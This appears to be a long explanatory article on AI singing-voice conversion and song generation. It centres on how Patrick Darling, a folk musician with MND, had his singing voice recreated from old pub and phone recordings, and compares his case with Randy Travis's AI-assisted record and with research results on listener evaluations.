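The software also has to track the guide's pitch correctly. *Composing for AI Voice Model Choir* (Collins, 2025) describes music that makes use of pitch-tracking errors. Collins, a composer at Durham University, tried two free programs, RVC and so-vits-svc, which hobbyists had already used to make fake songs by famous singers. The guide tracks were vocal improvisations, plain speech and a tenor horn played by a complete beginner. The programs reproduced the guide's rhythm with inhuman precision. But so-vits-svc, on its default setting, often misread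 the pitch, and its errors differed from one celebrity voice to another, producing strange harmonies that Collins kept. Anyone using so-vits-svc to restore a lost voice would have to find and correct the misread notes.

### What listeners think of converted voices

The best comparison of these systems comes from the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest in which teams convert the same recordings and a large panel of listeners judges the results. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest round and summarises the previous one, held in 2023. In that earlier round, listeners rated the top entry as natural as real singing, at about 3.9 out of 5 for both. But they accepted the best entry as the target singer only 65% of the time, compared with 80% for real recordings of that singer.

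In the 2025 round, systems had the harder task of changing how a person sang, for example from a plain style to a breathy one, while keeping the same person's voice. Five systems did as well as real recordings on identity, or close enough that the difference could be chance. This is less of an advance on 2023 than it seems, because the input recording was already of the right singer, whereas the 2023 systems had to replace one singer's voice with another's. Listeners also accepted the real recordings only about 70% of the time, which made it hard to tell a good copy from a perfect one.

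The systems were less successful at reproducing style. The best one scored about 70% for matching the requested style, compared with 90% for real singing, and the top score for naturalness was about 3.7, compared with 3.9 for real singing. On average, the systems scored lowest for style on breathy singing (37%), slides (43%) and vibrato (44%), and highest on falsetto (49%). The three hardest styles all depend on changes from moment to moment, which a fixed description of a voice doesn't capture.

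In ordinary conversion, the guide singer supplies those changes, so the result can have the right voice but the guide's singing habits. A guide who knows the original singer's habits can imitate them, and an editor can correct the guide's changes afterwards.

Conversion can work without an enormous training set. *HQ-SVC* (2025) describes a system trained on two public collections of Mandarin singing. Zhang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation*, compared it with three other systems, including their own, using 30 listeners. *HQ-SVC* followed the guide's pitch contour most closely and scored highest for sound quality, at 4.0 out of 5. Listeners rated all four almost equally, between 3.7 and 3.8, for likeness, which matters most to someone who wants a voice back.

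Poor recordings make the task harder. A guide vocal taken from a finished song often carries echo, backing singers or traces of the instruments. In *R2-SVC*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing model, Seed-VC, to recover clean singing from recordings to which they had added echo, reverberation, harmonies and pitch errors. The table gives listeners' average scores, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5, for guide vocals from ordinary clips and from clips with studio problems.

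| System | Naturalness, ordinary clips | Likeness, ordinary clips | Naturalness, difficult clips | Likeness, difficult clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC | 2.75 | 1.90 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| R2-SVC | 2.75 | 2.06 | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The extra training made little difference on ordinary clips but more than doubled the likeness score on difficult ones, to a still mediocre 2.64. The words were also harder to recognise in the difficult clips, partly because these included unclear pronunciation and more complex singing. Speech-recognition software got about 13% of written characters wrong on R2-SVC's ordinary clips and 26% on the difficult ones.

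These results also show why researchers still need human listeners. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of their system that had learned timbre and style from singing, the automatic likeness score on difficult clips rose from 76% to 81%, while the listeners' score fell from 2.64 to 2.19. The automatic score was based on speaker embeddings, which capture little about style. Violeta and colleagues found that even the best automatic measures agreed imperfectly with their panel, with rank correlations of up to about 0.8.

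Zheng and colleagues tested noisy guide vocals in this experiment but did not vary the quality of the target recordings. Someone who has lost their voice has the reverse problem, because a friend can record a clean guide vocal but any poor recordings of the lost voice can't be redone.

### Randy Travis

The American country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 that left him with aphasia, a language disorder that severely limits his speech. He can now sing only a few words at a time. On 3 May 2024 he released "Where That Came From", his first new song in more than a decade. The voice on it sounds like his, but another singer, James Dupré, sang the underlying vocal.

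Dupré had recorded the song in 2011, but it never came out. He told KRMG, an Oklahoma radio station, that it was one of his favourites of all his recordings. His voice resembles Travis's, and he now sings Travis's hits on tour with Travis's old band. Anchorage Daily News' *Randy Travis's beautiful baritone was lost. AI helped him sing again* (2024) reports that Dupré received a credit for the "vocal bed" and, according to the record label, a fee.

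Kyle Lehning, Travis's longtime producer, gives the fullest account of the process in ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back*. Developers in London built two models from recordings of Travis's voice without the instruments, one using 12 recordings and the other using 42 dating from 1985 to 2013. Lehning ran Dupré's vocal through the models and about five minutes later heard a version he estimates was 70 or 75% of the way to the finished record.

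The AI had replaced Dupré's timbre with Travis's, but the melody and most of the phrasing came from Dupré's performance. Lehning and Casey Wood, an engineer who had also worked with Travis for decades, spent months picking the best parts of the two models' versions and editing whatever didn't sound like Travis. They changed the speed of the vibrato, and slowed and relaxed some of the phrases to match Travis's laid-back singing.

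Other accounts fit this one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A.I., Art, and Copyright* (2025) describes a production team using AI to modify a human singer's vocal track until it matched Travis's voice. CBS News' *More than a decade after a stroke, Randy Travis sings again* says the program "overlays" Travis's voice on Dupré's singing, though conversion generates a single new vocal rather than two voices sounding at once. Warner Music Nashville, the label, emphasises the human work and says Lehning and Travis were in charge throughout. It had a commercial reason to say so, because many musicians were campaigning that year against AI copies of their voices, but Lehning's description of particular edits makes the claim believable.

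Cris Lacy, co-president of the label, admitted that "we don't exactly know how to get here again", and CBS News reported that a second song was proving harder. Websites already offered to turn anyone's singing into Travis's, but Lacy thought the results sounded bad. Warner made its version using studio recordings from nearly three decades, a guide singer with a similar voice and a producer who had worked with Travis for 40 years. A folk singer with a few rough recordings and a worsening disease is unlikely to have all three.

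The recording also let Travis be heard in concert, though it didn't let him sing live. At a show in Kentucky in November 2024, Dupré sang the first verse and chorus of "Where That Came From", then stepped back from the microphone. The AI-assisted vocal played over the speakers for the second verse while Travis sat on the stage.

### Whole songs from a description

A music generator turns typed lyrics and a description, such as "slow folk song with fiddle and a male voice", into a finished recording with singing and instruments, without a score or a guide singer. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) names Jukebox, from 2020, as an early system that could produce full songs with vocals. Its sound quality was low, and a song took hours to generate. Progress sped up in 2023, first with short instrumental clips and then with complete songs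 from commercial products.

Most of these systems work in one of two ways. In the first, a program compresses recorded music into tokens, short codes like those some speech cloners use. A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, given the lyrics and description, and generates a new sequence that a decoder turns into sound. The second applies diffusion to a compressed form of the audio. Many newer systems combine the two: a language model generates an outline of the song, and a diffusion or flow-matching model fills in the sound.

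*JAM* (2025) describes systems that generate the singing first and then an accompaniment to fit it, and others that produce both together. In *LeVo 2* (2026), one model works out the song as a whole, and a smaller model uses its output to predict separate tokens for the voice and the backing in parallel. Each prediction draws on the preceding tokens for both parts, which helps keep the voice and the backing together.

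In their basic form, all these systems use a model that generates the melody. The model has learned the usual patterns of a slow folk tune, for example, from a huge number of songs, and it fits the user's words to a similar tune. It also determines where the singer breathes, which words to stretch and how to approach a high note. The user can rewrite the description, ask for more versions and keep the best one. Eleven Music, the generator used for Darling's song, is a commercial system, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that many companies disclose only part of how their systems work.

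A written description such as "male voice" specifies only a general type of singer. Zhang and colleagues built a generator that could also take a speaker embedding, and trained it in stages. It first learned to make songs from text. It then learned voice conversion, which means copying a voice onto an existing performance, with the embedding as its only information about whose voice to produce. After that, it learned to use the embedding in new songs. On an automated measure of voice similarity it scored 69%, the highest of five generators. Without the conversion stage, it scored 53%.

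In the listening test, though, YuE, an older and larger generator trained on 650,000 hours of audio, had the highest typical scores for likeness and sound quality. The words were a weak point for all five generators. Zhang and colleagues' generator did best, but speech-recognition software still misidentified about a fifth of the speech sounds in its output. Some of those errors may be the software's, since sung words are hard to transcribe.

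The same model could also convert a guide vocal and compose a new accompaniment in one go. Listeners rated the fit between voice and backing 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 for three other conversion systems that relied on a separate program for the backing. But the new vocal lost some of the original singer's phrasing. The correlation between its pitch contour and the guide's was 0.66, down from 0.77 when the model only converted the voice.

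## Patrick Darling's illness and the making of his singing voice, 2014 to January 2026

Software could copy Patrick Darling's singing because recordings of some of his performances, from about ten years in a band, survived on people's phones. He came from Derbyshire, had been playing and composing since he was 14, and moved to Bristol to study music. In 2014 he answered a Facebook post announcing that a founder of The Ceili, a local Irish folk band, was leaving. According to SXSW London's *Patrick Darling & The Ceili House Band w/ ElevenLabs* (2026), he was a student who loved Irish folk and heavy metal, and he quickly became the heart of the band. He sang and played banjo, guitar and melodica, a small keyboard that the player blows into, in nearly 400 performances. The group renamed itself The Ceili House Band in 2021, when only one original member was left.

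### First symptoms and diagnosis

In 2021 Darling found that he couldn't tap his left foot as fast as his right. He noticed it early because musicians tap their feet a lot, but he ignored it for about a year. By April 2022 the foot was stiff and slow, and he kept tripping because he could no longer lift his toes properly. His day job was on boats, and one night he lost his balance while holding a bunch of rope and fell overboard.

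His own account of this is in the MND Association's *Meet Patrick* (2025), based on an October 2024 interview. The charity gives only his first name, but the BBC's *Musician's failure to keep rhythm was sign of MND* uses his full name with some of the same quotations and the charity's photographs. The BBC reports that the fall led to his diagnosis, though Darling remembers a year and a half to two years of tests first. He had several MRI scans, which he enjoyed for the sensory deprivation, and tests of how well his nerves carried signals. He also had two lumbar punctures, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine, and liked those least. Each test ruled something out until only MND remained.

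The weakness spread from his left leg to his right, then to his arms, hands and finally his voice. He lost the ability to stand on stage, then to play the banjo, and then to perform at all. According to press reports, he began to sit for performances in August 2023 and last appeared with the band in spring 2024.

Published accounts disagree about Darling's diagnosis. ElevenLabs and The Star say he was 29 when he was diagnosed, and ElevenLabs calls the disease "Motor Neuron Disease/ALS". The MND Association reports that doctors diagnosed primary lateral sclerosis (PLS), a rarer form of MND that usually progresses much more slowly, in December 2023, when he was 30. The BBC also says he was diagnosed in 2023, at 30.

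The later age, 30, looks more likely. Darling was 32 in February 2026, so he turned 30 between February 2023 and February 2024, which fits a diagnosis at 30 in December 2023. He had ignored the problem with his foot until April 2022, and at least 18 months of tests after that would have ended in October 2023 or later.

The name of the disease is harder to settle. ElevenLabs may be using "ALS" in the broad American sense, or his neurologists may have revised his diagnosis after the 2024 interview, as sometimes happens with PLS. His decline would fit a revised diagnosis, since he went from a slow foot to speaking only a few words in about five years, which is fast for PLS. But some people with PLS do worse than average, and only Darling and his doctors know his current diagnosis.

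### Composing for other people's hands

Darling had built much of his life on physical skills. Besides singing and playing, he painted models, had worked as a barista and had trained as a barber. He told the MND Association that he kept using these skills for as long as he could and had "grieved every one of them". He said losing them was the hardest part of the disease because they made him feel like himself.

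He could still compose, and a grant from the charity helped him buy music software for his laptop. By October 2024 he was spending most of his time writing music with it. He gave the music to his guitarist as tablature, notation that shows which string to press and at which fret, so the guitarist could play it without a demonstration.

This arrangement worked for instruments because another guitarist can play the right notes. A friend could also have sung Darling's songs, but in the friend's own voice.

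### A copy of his speaking voice

Darling's voice had already changed by the time of that interview. He said he didn't sound like he used to and was thinking "100 times faster than I can speak". Voice banking would have copied the weakened voice, as it did for Ian Barry and Mike Willis. Darling had also refused to meet or talk to anyone else with MND for well over a year, so he may have missed one way patients hear about banking in time.

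Richard Cave, a speech therapist, used older recordings instead. In 2025 he and Darling cloned Darling's speaking voice with ElevenLabs' software, and Darling now uses the clone for everyday conversation. AudioShake's *Returning the Voice of a Singer with ALS* introduces Cave as director of a centre for digital language inclusion at University College London, and ElevenLabs lists him as a member of its Partnerships team. The Star quotes him calling the quality of ElevenLabs' voices "unmatched". He has worked with MND patients for years and may well be right, but he was praising his employer's product, and the Star identifies him only as a speech therapist.

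Press reports give about ten minutes of clear audio as the usual requirement for such a clone. That is far more than the company's instant clone needs and well short of the half hour recommended for its professional one. According to *Voice cloning*, ElevenLabs' current guide for customers, audio beyond two or three minutes improves an instant clone little and can make the voice less stable. Ten minutes may have been a therapist's rule of thumb, or the requirement may have changed. Neither Cave nor the company has said which kind of clone Darling has.

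Verification would have been a problem with the professional kind. To prevent people from copying someone else's voice, ElevenLabs asks each customer to read a few lines into a microphone and checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. It advises customers to speak in a similar style to those recordings. Someone whose speech has changed badly could fail, even though the voice is their own. The company can reset failed attempts on request, and Darling was working with one of its staff, so this need not have stopped him, but a patient applying alone would find it harder.

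### Finding recordings of him singing

To recreate Darling's singing voice, Cave needed recordings of him singing, and the ones available were poor. Some were phone videos from noisy pubs, and others were of him singing in his kitchen. According to AudioShake, his singing survived only in mixed recordings, such as band tracks and phone videos, with background noise throughout. Nobody had kept the separate tracks, or stems, that a recording studio would have.

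These recordings were poor, but they contained his held notes and vibrato, which no sample of his speech would have. They also varied, because a singer has to push his voice to be heard over a banjo, a fiddle and a crowd in a pub, but can sing softly in his kitchen. A model needs examples of both to sing both ways. But ElevenLabs warns customers against mixing animated and subdued recordings in one sample, because the software then has no single voice to copy and may become unstable. It also advises them to choose a few excellent clips over many uneven ones. That advice is for speech, but the same difficulty probably applies to singing.

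Cave learned about AudioShake, a company that sells software for separating recordings, through the American charity Bridging Voice. He used the software to extract Darling's voice from the band tracks and phone videos. ElevenLabs has its own tool for isolating voices, which Simon Poole had used to remove the sound of a television from Sarah Ezekiel's home video. Neither company explains why Cave used an outside supplier, but separating singing from a live band is a different problem from separating speech from the sound of a television.

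### How software separates a voice from a band

AudioShake does not describe its method. A common one turns the recording into a spectrogram, a kind of chart that many singing models also use, and treats it as a grid in which each column covers a fraction of a second, each row covers a narrow band of frequencies, and each cell holds a number for the amount of sound in that band at that moment.

The sounds of a voice and a fiddle mostly fall in different cells. If Darling sang an A at 220 hertz, his voice would also produce sound at multiples of that frequency, such as 440, 660 and 880 hertz. A fiddle playing the D above it would produce sound at about 294, 587 and 881 hertz, and only the third of these nearly coincides with a frequency in his voice.

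The software gives every cell a number between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a mask. If V is the amount of voice in a cell and I the amount of everything else, the ideal value is

M = V / (V + I)

Suppose a cell holds 3 units of voice and 1 of instruments. The mask is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and multiplying the 4 units in the recording by 0.75 leaves the 3 units of voice. A cell containing only voice gets a mask of 1 and stays the same, while one containing only banjo gets a mask of 0 and goes silent. The software then turns the masked grid back into sound.

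Even an ideal mask leaves in some of the instruments, because it turns down everything in a cell by the same proportion. Of the 3 units left in the example, 2.25 come from the voice and 0.75 from the instruments, so the loudness is right but the sound is still a mixture. This matters little if the voice and instruments share few cells, but much more if the fiddle plays the same tune as the singer, as it often does in folk music, because nearly all their frequencies then coincide.

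The software also has to estimate the mask, because a recording contains only the total in each cell. Developers train a neural network on songds for which they have separate stems. They mix the stems, have the network predict a mask from the mixture, and adjust the network to bring the result closer to the real vocal. After training on many songs, it can detect the typical patterns of a voice in a new recording. The table shows how a few wrong estimates would change three cells.

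| What is happening | Voice | Other sound | Ideal mask | Guessed mask | Sound left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sung vowel over a fiddle | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| A banjo note between two words | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| An "s" under the noise of a crowd | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the first two cells the guess is too high and some of the instrument gets through, which engineers call leakage. In the third it is too low, and more than half of the consonant disappears. Developers can reduce one kind of error, but this usually increases the other. Some newer systems generate the separated sound directly instead of calculating a mask, but they have the same trade-off.

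Better masks alone won't isolate Darling's voice in pub recordings, because a network trained to separate singing from instruments keeps anything that sounds like singing, including a bandmate's harmony or customers joining in the chorus. Removing those voices requires software that can also tell one singer from another. Echo is similarly hard to remove, because the sound bouncing off a kitchen wall is Darling's own voice, slightly delayed.

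### What leakage does to a clone

Voice-cloning software is given a sample and instructed to produce more of the same, so it doesn't distinguish the singer's voice from other sounds, such as a faint banjo in an old recording. ElevenLabs tells customers that its software will try to copy everything about the performance, including the pauses, the breathing and the "ums". The company therefore asks for a recording of a single voice without background noise or echo.

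If traces of fiddle remain under every held note, the clone's own held notes may sound thin and metallic. If the separation has removed the quiet parts of consonants, the clone may lisp or mumble, which would be particularly unfortunate for someone whose illness slurred his speech. Echo from a kitchen recording can make the voice sound as if it were still in the kitchen, even over a clean studio backing.

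Faults that occur in every clip are worse than faults that vary, because the model treats them as part of the voice. If a different noise remains in each clip, a model trained on all of them is more likely to learn what they share, which is the singer's voice. Cave could therefore have gained more from recordings made in several places than from a longer recording made in one pub, although nobody has published a test of this on Darling's voice or described how Cave chose the clips.

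Everyone who has spoken publicly about the recreated voice was impressed. AudioShake claims that it matched Darling's natural singing voice, and The Star calls it "indistinguishable from the one he lost". Darling said more modestly that it was wonderful and "definitely sounds like me". His opinion matters most because he knows the voice best and it is his to accept or reject. But his opinion isn't a measurement, and singers hear their own voices differently from how other people hear them.

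Nobody has published a blind test of Darling's cloned voice, though one would be possible because, unlike Ezekiel, he has other recordings. Researchers could hold one back, have the clone sing the same song, put both versions through the same separation software and ask people who knew the band which was which.

### Eleven Music

Eleven Music, a music generator from ElevenLabs, produced the song. ElevenLabs launched it on 5 August 2025, about six months before the London event. Like other generators, it turns a description and lyrics into a song within minutes. The user can then change the words or sound of one section, or regenerate that section while leaving the rest alone.

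ElevenLabs announced that it had built the model in partnership with artists, labels and publishers, a selling point at a time when musicians were suing other AI companies for training on their records without permission. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* also refers to a licensed music model. But the two partners ElevenLabs named at the launch, the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, had agreed to take part in a later model, Eleven Music Pro. In the announcement, ElevenLabs credited the first model to "a range of partners" without naming them or the recordings they supplied.

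Darling's song almost certainly came from that first model, because ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2*, which presents the second model to software developers, dates from June 2026. Several features that would have suited his project arrived only with the second model.

### Six weeks on one song

Darling and Cave spent about six weeks refining "Ghost of a Man I Never Met", so they must have started by about New Year to finish in time for 11 February. Since the generator takes only minutes to produce a version, they presumably spent most of the six weeks listening, choosing and revising. If a line came out too fast or a word was unclear, they could change the description or the spelling and generate the section again. Darling communicates through assistive technology, so he would have had to type most of his corrections, including those a singer would normally make by singing the line.

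The lyrics are Darling's clearest contribution. ElevenLabs says that he wrote the song entirely in his own words, and no other account contradicts this. One line, shown on a screen during the performance, is "So I sit and dwell on that tolling bell".

The origin of the music is less clear. ElevenLabs describes the song as "composed by Patrick" and also as built with Eleven Music. The Star reports that he "composed the music using ElevenLabs" and combined it with his lyrics. This could mean that he described a mood and some instruments, then picked his favourite from dozens of generated tunes. It could also mean that he had a tune in mind, perhaps one he had already written on his laptop, and kept revising until the software came close to it.

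The second would have been difficult with the tools that ElevenLabs has described. Eleven Music works from text, and its documentation describes no way to give it a written melody. A later feature, Audio Reference, lets a user upload about 30 seconds of music as a guide, but it works only with the second and later models, and it influences the general sound without copying the tune. Unless Darling and Cave had access to other tools, the generator probably produced at least the details of the melody. Darling could still have shaped the song a great deal by rejecting versions over six weeks, especially as he had been writing songs since he was a teenager.

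| Part of the song | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Old recordings of the voice | Darling, alone and with the band |
| Isolated vocals | AudioShake's software, which Cave operated |
| The singing voice | ElevenLabs' software, using the vocals that Cave had prepared |
| Lyrics | Darling |
| Tune and arrangement | Darling and Eleven Music, in unknown proportions |
| Timing, slides and breaths in the vocal | Probably the software, with Darling and Cave choosing among versions |

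The last row is an inference from how music generators usually work. No account of Darling's song mentions a guide singer like James Dupré, who supplied most of the phrasing on Randy Travis's record. If there wasn't one, the software determined how the voice approached each high note, perhaps using patterns learned from Darling's recordings.

### How the voice got into the song

How much it could have learned from him depends on how ElevenLabs connected the clone to the music generator, which neither the company nor Cave has explained publicly. ElevenLabs says that Cave and Darling recreated the singing voice "using Eleven Music" and then built the song "around his restored vocal model". Cave's *Patrick Darling sings again at SXSW London* reports that another musician, the rapper Abdi Omar, also used Eleven Music with a custom voice clone, but it doesn't explain how the two fit together either.

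ElevenLabs may have trained a copy of the music generator further on Darling's isolated vocals. The generator would then have produced the song directly in his voice, and might have picked up some of his phrasing as well as his timbre. Alternatively, the generator may have first made the song with an invented singer, and a second program may have converted that vocal into Darling's voice. The timbre would then be his, but the slides and pauses would mostly come from the invented singer. A third possibility is that the generator took a speaker embedding along with the lyrics, as the research system built by Zhang and colleagues does.

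ElevenLabs now sells something very close to the first. Its *Music Finetunes* describes a feature that trains a personal version of the music generator on a customer's own recordings. The customer can upload up to 50 tracks, each ten seconds to ten minutes long, with a combined limit of 250 minutes. The new version is ready in five to ten minutes. It learns the instruments, rhythm and production style of the tracks, and the vocal style if they contain singing. In *Introducing Music Finetunes in ElevenCreative*, the company suggests uploading stems and demos as well as finished songs, and says the new version can generate vocals alone. Isolated vocals like the ones Cave extracted would suit it well.

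It is uncertain whether Finetunes existed when Cave and Darling were making the song. ElevenLabs had listed the feature among the product announcements on its website by 12 March 2026, a month after the performance, but the launch date is not public. Customers may have had the feature in January, or Cave may have used an early version as a member of staff. Finetunes worked with the first music model, so there was no technical obstacle.

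Copyright may also have been a factor. ElevenLabs rejects uploads of copyrighted music even when the customer is the performer, except from certain business customers that own everything they upload. It might accept a traditional ballad that Darling sang in his kitchen, but not a band track of someone else's song, even with the instruments removed, because someone else would still have written the song.

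The company has since released a feature designed for this purpose, called Vocals. Mulliner explains in *Introducing Vocals, a consistent voice for your ElevenMusic songs* that a user can upload existing music and save the voice for use in any number of new songs. The software learns the voice's "tone, texture, and style". Vocals needs the second music model, so it came too late for "Ghost of a Man I Never Met", at least in that form.

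ElevenLabs plans to withdraw its first music model on 31 January 2027, and Finetunes made for it do not work with the second. If Darling's singing voice is a Finetune of the first model, someone will have to rebuild it from the old recordings, unless someone already has.

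## The London performance of 11 February 2026

"Ghost of a Man I Never Met" had its first public performance at the ElevenLabs Summit, the company's free, day-long conference for executives and software developers. Most of the audience had come to hear about AI for business. Speakers included the heads of the payments company Klarna and the games studio Supercell. According to *Voice of Technology*, ElevenLabs' page advertising the event, the company reviewed each registration, sent venue details only to people who had signed up, and did not plan a public broadcast. It later put a film of Darling's performance online.

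In *Inside the ElevenLabs summit*, Wejchert, an outside reporter who was in the room, describes Darling's performance as the most emotionally powerful moment of the day. She was 17 and writing for a magazine run by teenagers. She puts attendance at the summit at more than a thousand, which is consistent with the company's figure of nearly 1,000 for the performance.

Gabi Leibowitz of ElevenLabs interviewed Darling on stage, and he answered through the clone of his speaking voice. He told the audience that losing his ability to sing had made him feel "like a lesser version of myself". He had probably written at least some of his answers beforehand. ElevenLabs quotes 37 words of his remarks about this loss, which would take nearly four minutes to type at ten words a minute, a good speed for eye gaze. One of the quoted sentences is almost identical to a statement he gave the press.

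Nick Cocking and Hari Ma of The Ceili House Band joined Darling for the song. Cocking, whom press reports call the band's guitarist, played mandolin, and Ma played fiddle. Darling sat in his wheelchair in front of a screen that showed the lyrics, with his family in the audience. He had kept performing after his diagnosis until spring 2024, so he had been away from the band for a little under two years. The Star counts his absence from the diagnosis.

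Darling told the BBC afterwards that he had felt part of the band again, and "like I was singing again". He also felt that people were seeing more of him than his illness.

### What was live

MIT Technology Review reports that the finished song played while Darling was on stage and his two bandmates played along. The mandolin and fiddle were therefore live, and the singing was a recording that Darling and Cave completed beforehand.

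A band has to play differently with a recorded voice. A singer in a pub can hold a note for as long as the room enjoys it, wait for a laugh to die down or repeat the chorus, and the musicians watch him and follow. Cocking and Ma had to rehearse to the recording's timing, because it would not adjust if either of them dropped a bar on the day.

Three publicity descriptions do not mention that the vocal was a recording. ElevenLabs lists the session as featuring "a live musical performance", and AudioShake writes that Darling sang "with his band playing live". Both descriptions are true of the two players. SXSW London's *Where Inclusivity, Technology and Musical Creativity Intersect with ElevenLabs* (2026), the programme entry for his June appearance, goes further and describes Darling himself as performing "live, in his own recreated voice".

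Particle.news' *AI-Recreated Voice Lets Patrick Darling Perform Live Again After MND*, a news summary that cites The Times, reports that Darling "directs vocal nuances by typing instructions". This more likely refers to the six weeks of preparation, when he could change an instruction and listen to the result, than to the concert. The summary describes his method in general, and he would have had no time to type instructions on stage. At ten words a minute, "Sing the last line more softly" would take more than half a minute to type, and the band would be well into the next verse by the time the music generator produced a new version. The quotation could also refer to his speaking clone, if he gives it written directions as Jules Rodriguez does with his.

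Nine months earlier, two performers in Omaha, Nebraska, had more control over a prepared voice. Michigan Public's *Two nonverbal actors star in a new opera* (2025) describes *Sensorium Ex*, an opera by Paola Prestini with a central character who cannot speak. Jakob Jordan, who has autism and a condition that makes speech physically difficult, shared the part with Kader Zioueche, who has cerebral palsy. A team led by the composer R. Luke DuBois used AI to build each of them a voice from the natural sounds he could make.

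The performers' words, like Darling's, were already recorded, but the performers could control their pace live. Sensors of the kind that detect an imminent car crash tracked their gestures during the performance. One gesture slowed the words down and another sped them up. The engineers chose crash sensors because a sensor fast and accurate enough to set off an airbag is also fast enough for music.

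The opera took five years to develop, and the two performers spoke rather than sang. Gesture control also requires movement, which advanced MND takes away. Brain implants may avoid this problem, and The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a trained singer with ALS has used one to sing a scale.

### How close the voice came to the old one

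The press made the strongest claim about the voice itself. The Star called it "indistinguishable" from the one Darling had lost, and The Independent's report, carried by Newswav, called it "virtually indistinguishable". Swallow's BBC report, *Artificial intelligence gave me my voice back*, gave only Darling's opinion that the voice sounded like him. The three reports share so many sentences that they almost certainly draw on the same agency copy or press release. The Star and The Independent therefore amount to one source for the claim, and neither cites a listening test or names anyone who compared the two voices.

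Cave, who made the voice with Darling, has described it as raspy and slightly off on some notes, and Darling has called it "a different version of me".

Cave's description need not be a criticism. If Darling's voice was rough in the pub and drifted on certain notes, a good copy would do the same. But a phone microphone in a loud room also adds roughness, and the software that removes the band can too. Nobody at the summit could have told from the song alone whether the roughness came from Darling's voice or from the recording and processing.

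Darling's remark is harder to reconcile with "indistinguishable", because it suggests that he, at least, can tell the difference. He can still think the voice sounds like him, just as people recognise themselves in old photographs but see a different version of themselves. He may also have been talking about more than the sound, since the song and the pub recordings come from different periods of his life.

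The audience's response doesn't show how closely the clone matched Darling's voice, because hardly anyone there had heard him sing before. His family and bandmates had, but not for nearly two years, and they badly wanted to hear him and were listening over a mandolin and a fiddle. Nobody has reported a blind test. In such a test, the clone would count as indistinguishable if it scored as well as Darling's real recordings, which might not score perfectly, since genuine recordings didn't in the singing conversion contests.

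Most of the technical detail about the voice comes from Cave, who works for ElevenLabs. His page on the company's website, *Richard Cave*, lists him as a consultant and includes the company's announcement of the performance among his articles. He probably knows the old recordings better than anyone except Darling, so his comment about the off notes is useful. It is also more persuasive because his work for ElevenLabs gave him a reason to leave it out.

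### Whether it was a world first

ElevenLabs' announcement first calls the performance "a world-first in voice AI" and later "what is believed to be a world-first live performance of its kind". *A world-first performance*, an entry on Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, lists an ElevenLabs post whose title makes the claim without "believed to be". Whether the claim is true depends on what "of its kind" means, which ElevenLabs has not defined.

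The London performance was not the first in which a singer who had lost his voice appeared on stage while an AI recreation of it sang with a live band. Randy Travis did that on tour in 2024. Almost all the musicians in Travis's band had toured with him before his stroke, according to the Anchorage Daily News, so Darling's reunion with old bandmates was not new either.

A living musician had also performed with an AI-recreated voice before February 2026. Business Today's *Sonu Nigam performs live duet with Mohammed Rafi using AI* (2025) reports that Nigam, an Indian singer, sang with a recreation of the voice of Rafi, a star who died in 1980, at a concert in Kashmir in November 2025.

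People who had lost their natural voices were also part of a synthetic choir several years earlier. *The Sound Voice Project* (Kemp and Conway, 2024) describes six short operatic pieces that grew out of workshops with 43 people who had experienced voice loss. CereProc, the company that rebuilt Roger Ebert's voice, wrote new software for the project that could sing words to a melody. It used voice samples from members of the choir Shout at Cancer, recorded before surgeons removed their voice boxes. The synthetic choir combined the voices of people who had had cancer into an ensemble, and did not give any one singer a solo voice back. Another piece was a "dual aria" about Paul Jameson, who was beginning to lose his speech to MND.

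Darling may well have been the first person with MND to appear on stage with a complete new song in an AI copy of his own singing voice. None of these earlier performances fits that narrower description. Casey Harrell, an American with ALS, had already sung short melodies through a brain implant, but as part of a research study. Cave has made a more modest claim, which Particle.news also reports, that Darling was the first patient to try this approach. Cave is in a good position to know that, at least for ElevenLabs' software.

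Travis's wife, Mary, made a similarly qualified claim when she testified in Washington in June 2024. She called his record the first AI song released with "full artist consent and involvement in a studio setting".

### Whether Darling was singing

Darling told the BBC that he felt like he was singing. In a later interview, which Cave quotes, he recalled his surprise at how "physically connected" he had felt to the AI voice "even though I was not actually singing". He found this hard to explain, and spoke of a "strange energy" that made him feel like a performer again.

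One argument for calling it singing is that much of the song was Darling's own. He wrote the words, spent weeks choosing and rejecting versions, and supplied the recordings that gave the voice its timbre. Cris Lacy of Warner Music Nashville made the same argument about Travis, saying, "It's still his vocal." Laurie Stras, a musicologist at the University of Southampton who works on music and disability, told the Anchorage Daily News that many disabled people who need vocal assistance care about having a voice they can call their own. She thinks it is good when disabled artists use technology to make music they otherwise could not.

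The way people talk about speech also supports this side. When Jules Rodriguez types a joke with his eyes and a voice clone speaks it, people say he told a joke, although his mouth did not move. It seems unfair to accept that he can talk through software but insist that Darling cannot sing through it.

The comparison has a weakness, though. Rodriguez chooses every word and decides when the audience will hear it, which is most of telling a joke. Much of singing is phrasing, and Darling could approve or reject the phrasing during the six weeks but could not change it on stage. The software probably produced at least part of the melody too.

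In *Singing for the Missing*, Cotton, de Vries and Tatar (2024) draw on their own experience as vocalists and musicians to explain why the body matters in singing. They quote the Indonesian singer Rully Shabara: "Your body [has] already decided what sound you make". In their account, a singer learns to feel and adjust her breath, vocal folds and mouth, and keeps adjusting them to suit the room as she performs. In a church, for example, she might sing her consonants more crisply so that the echo doesn't blur them. The London recording could not change in this way, and software had generated any breath sounds between its lines.

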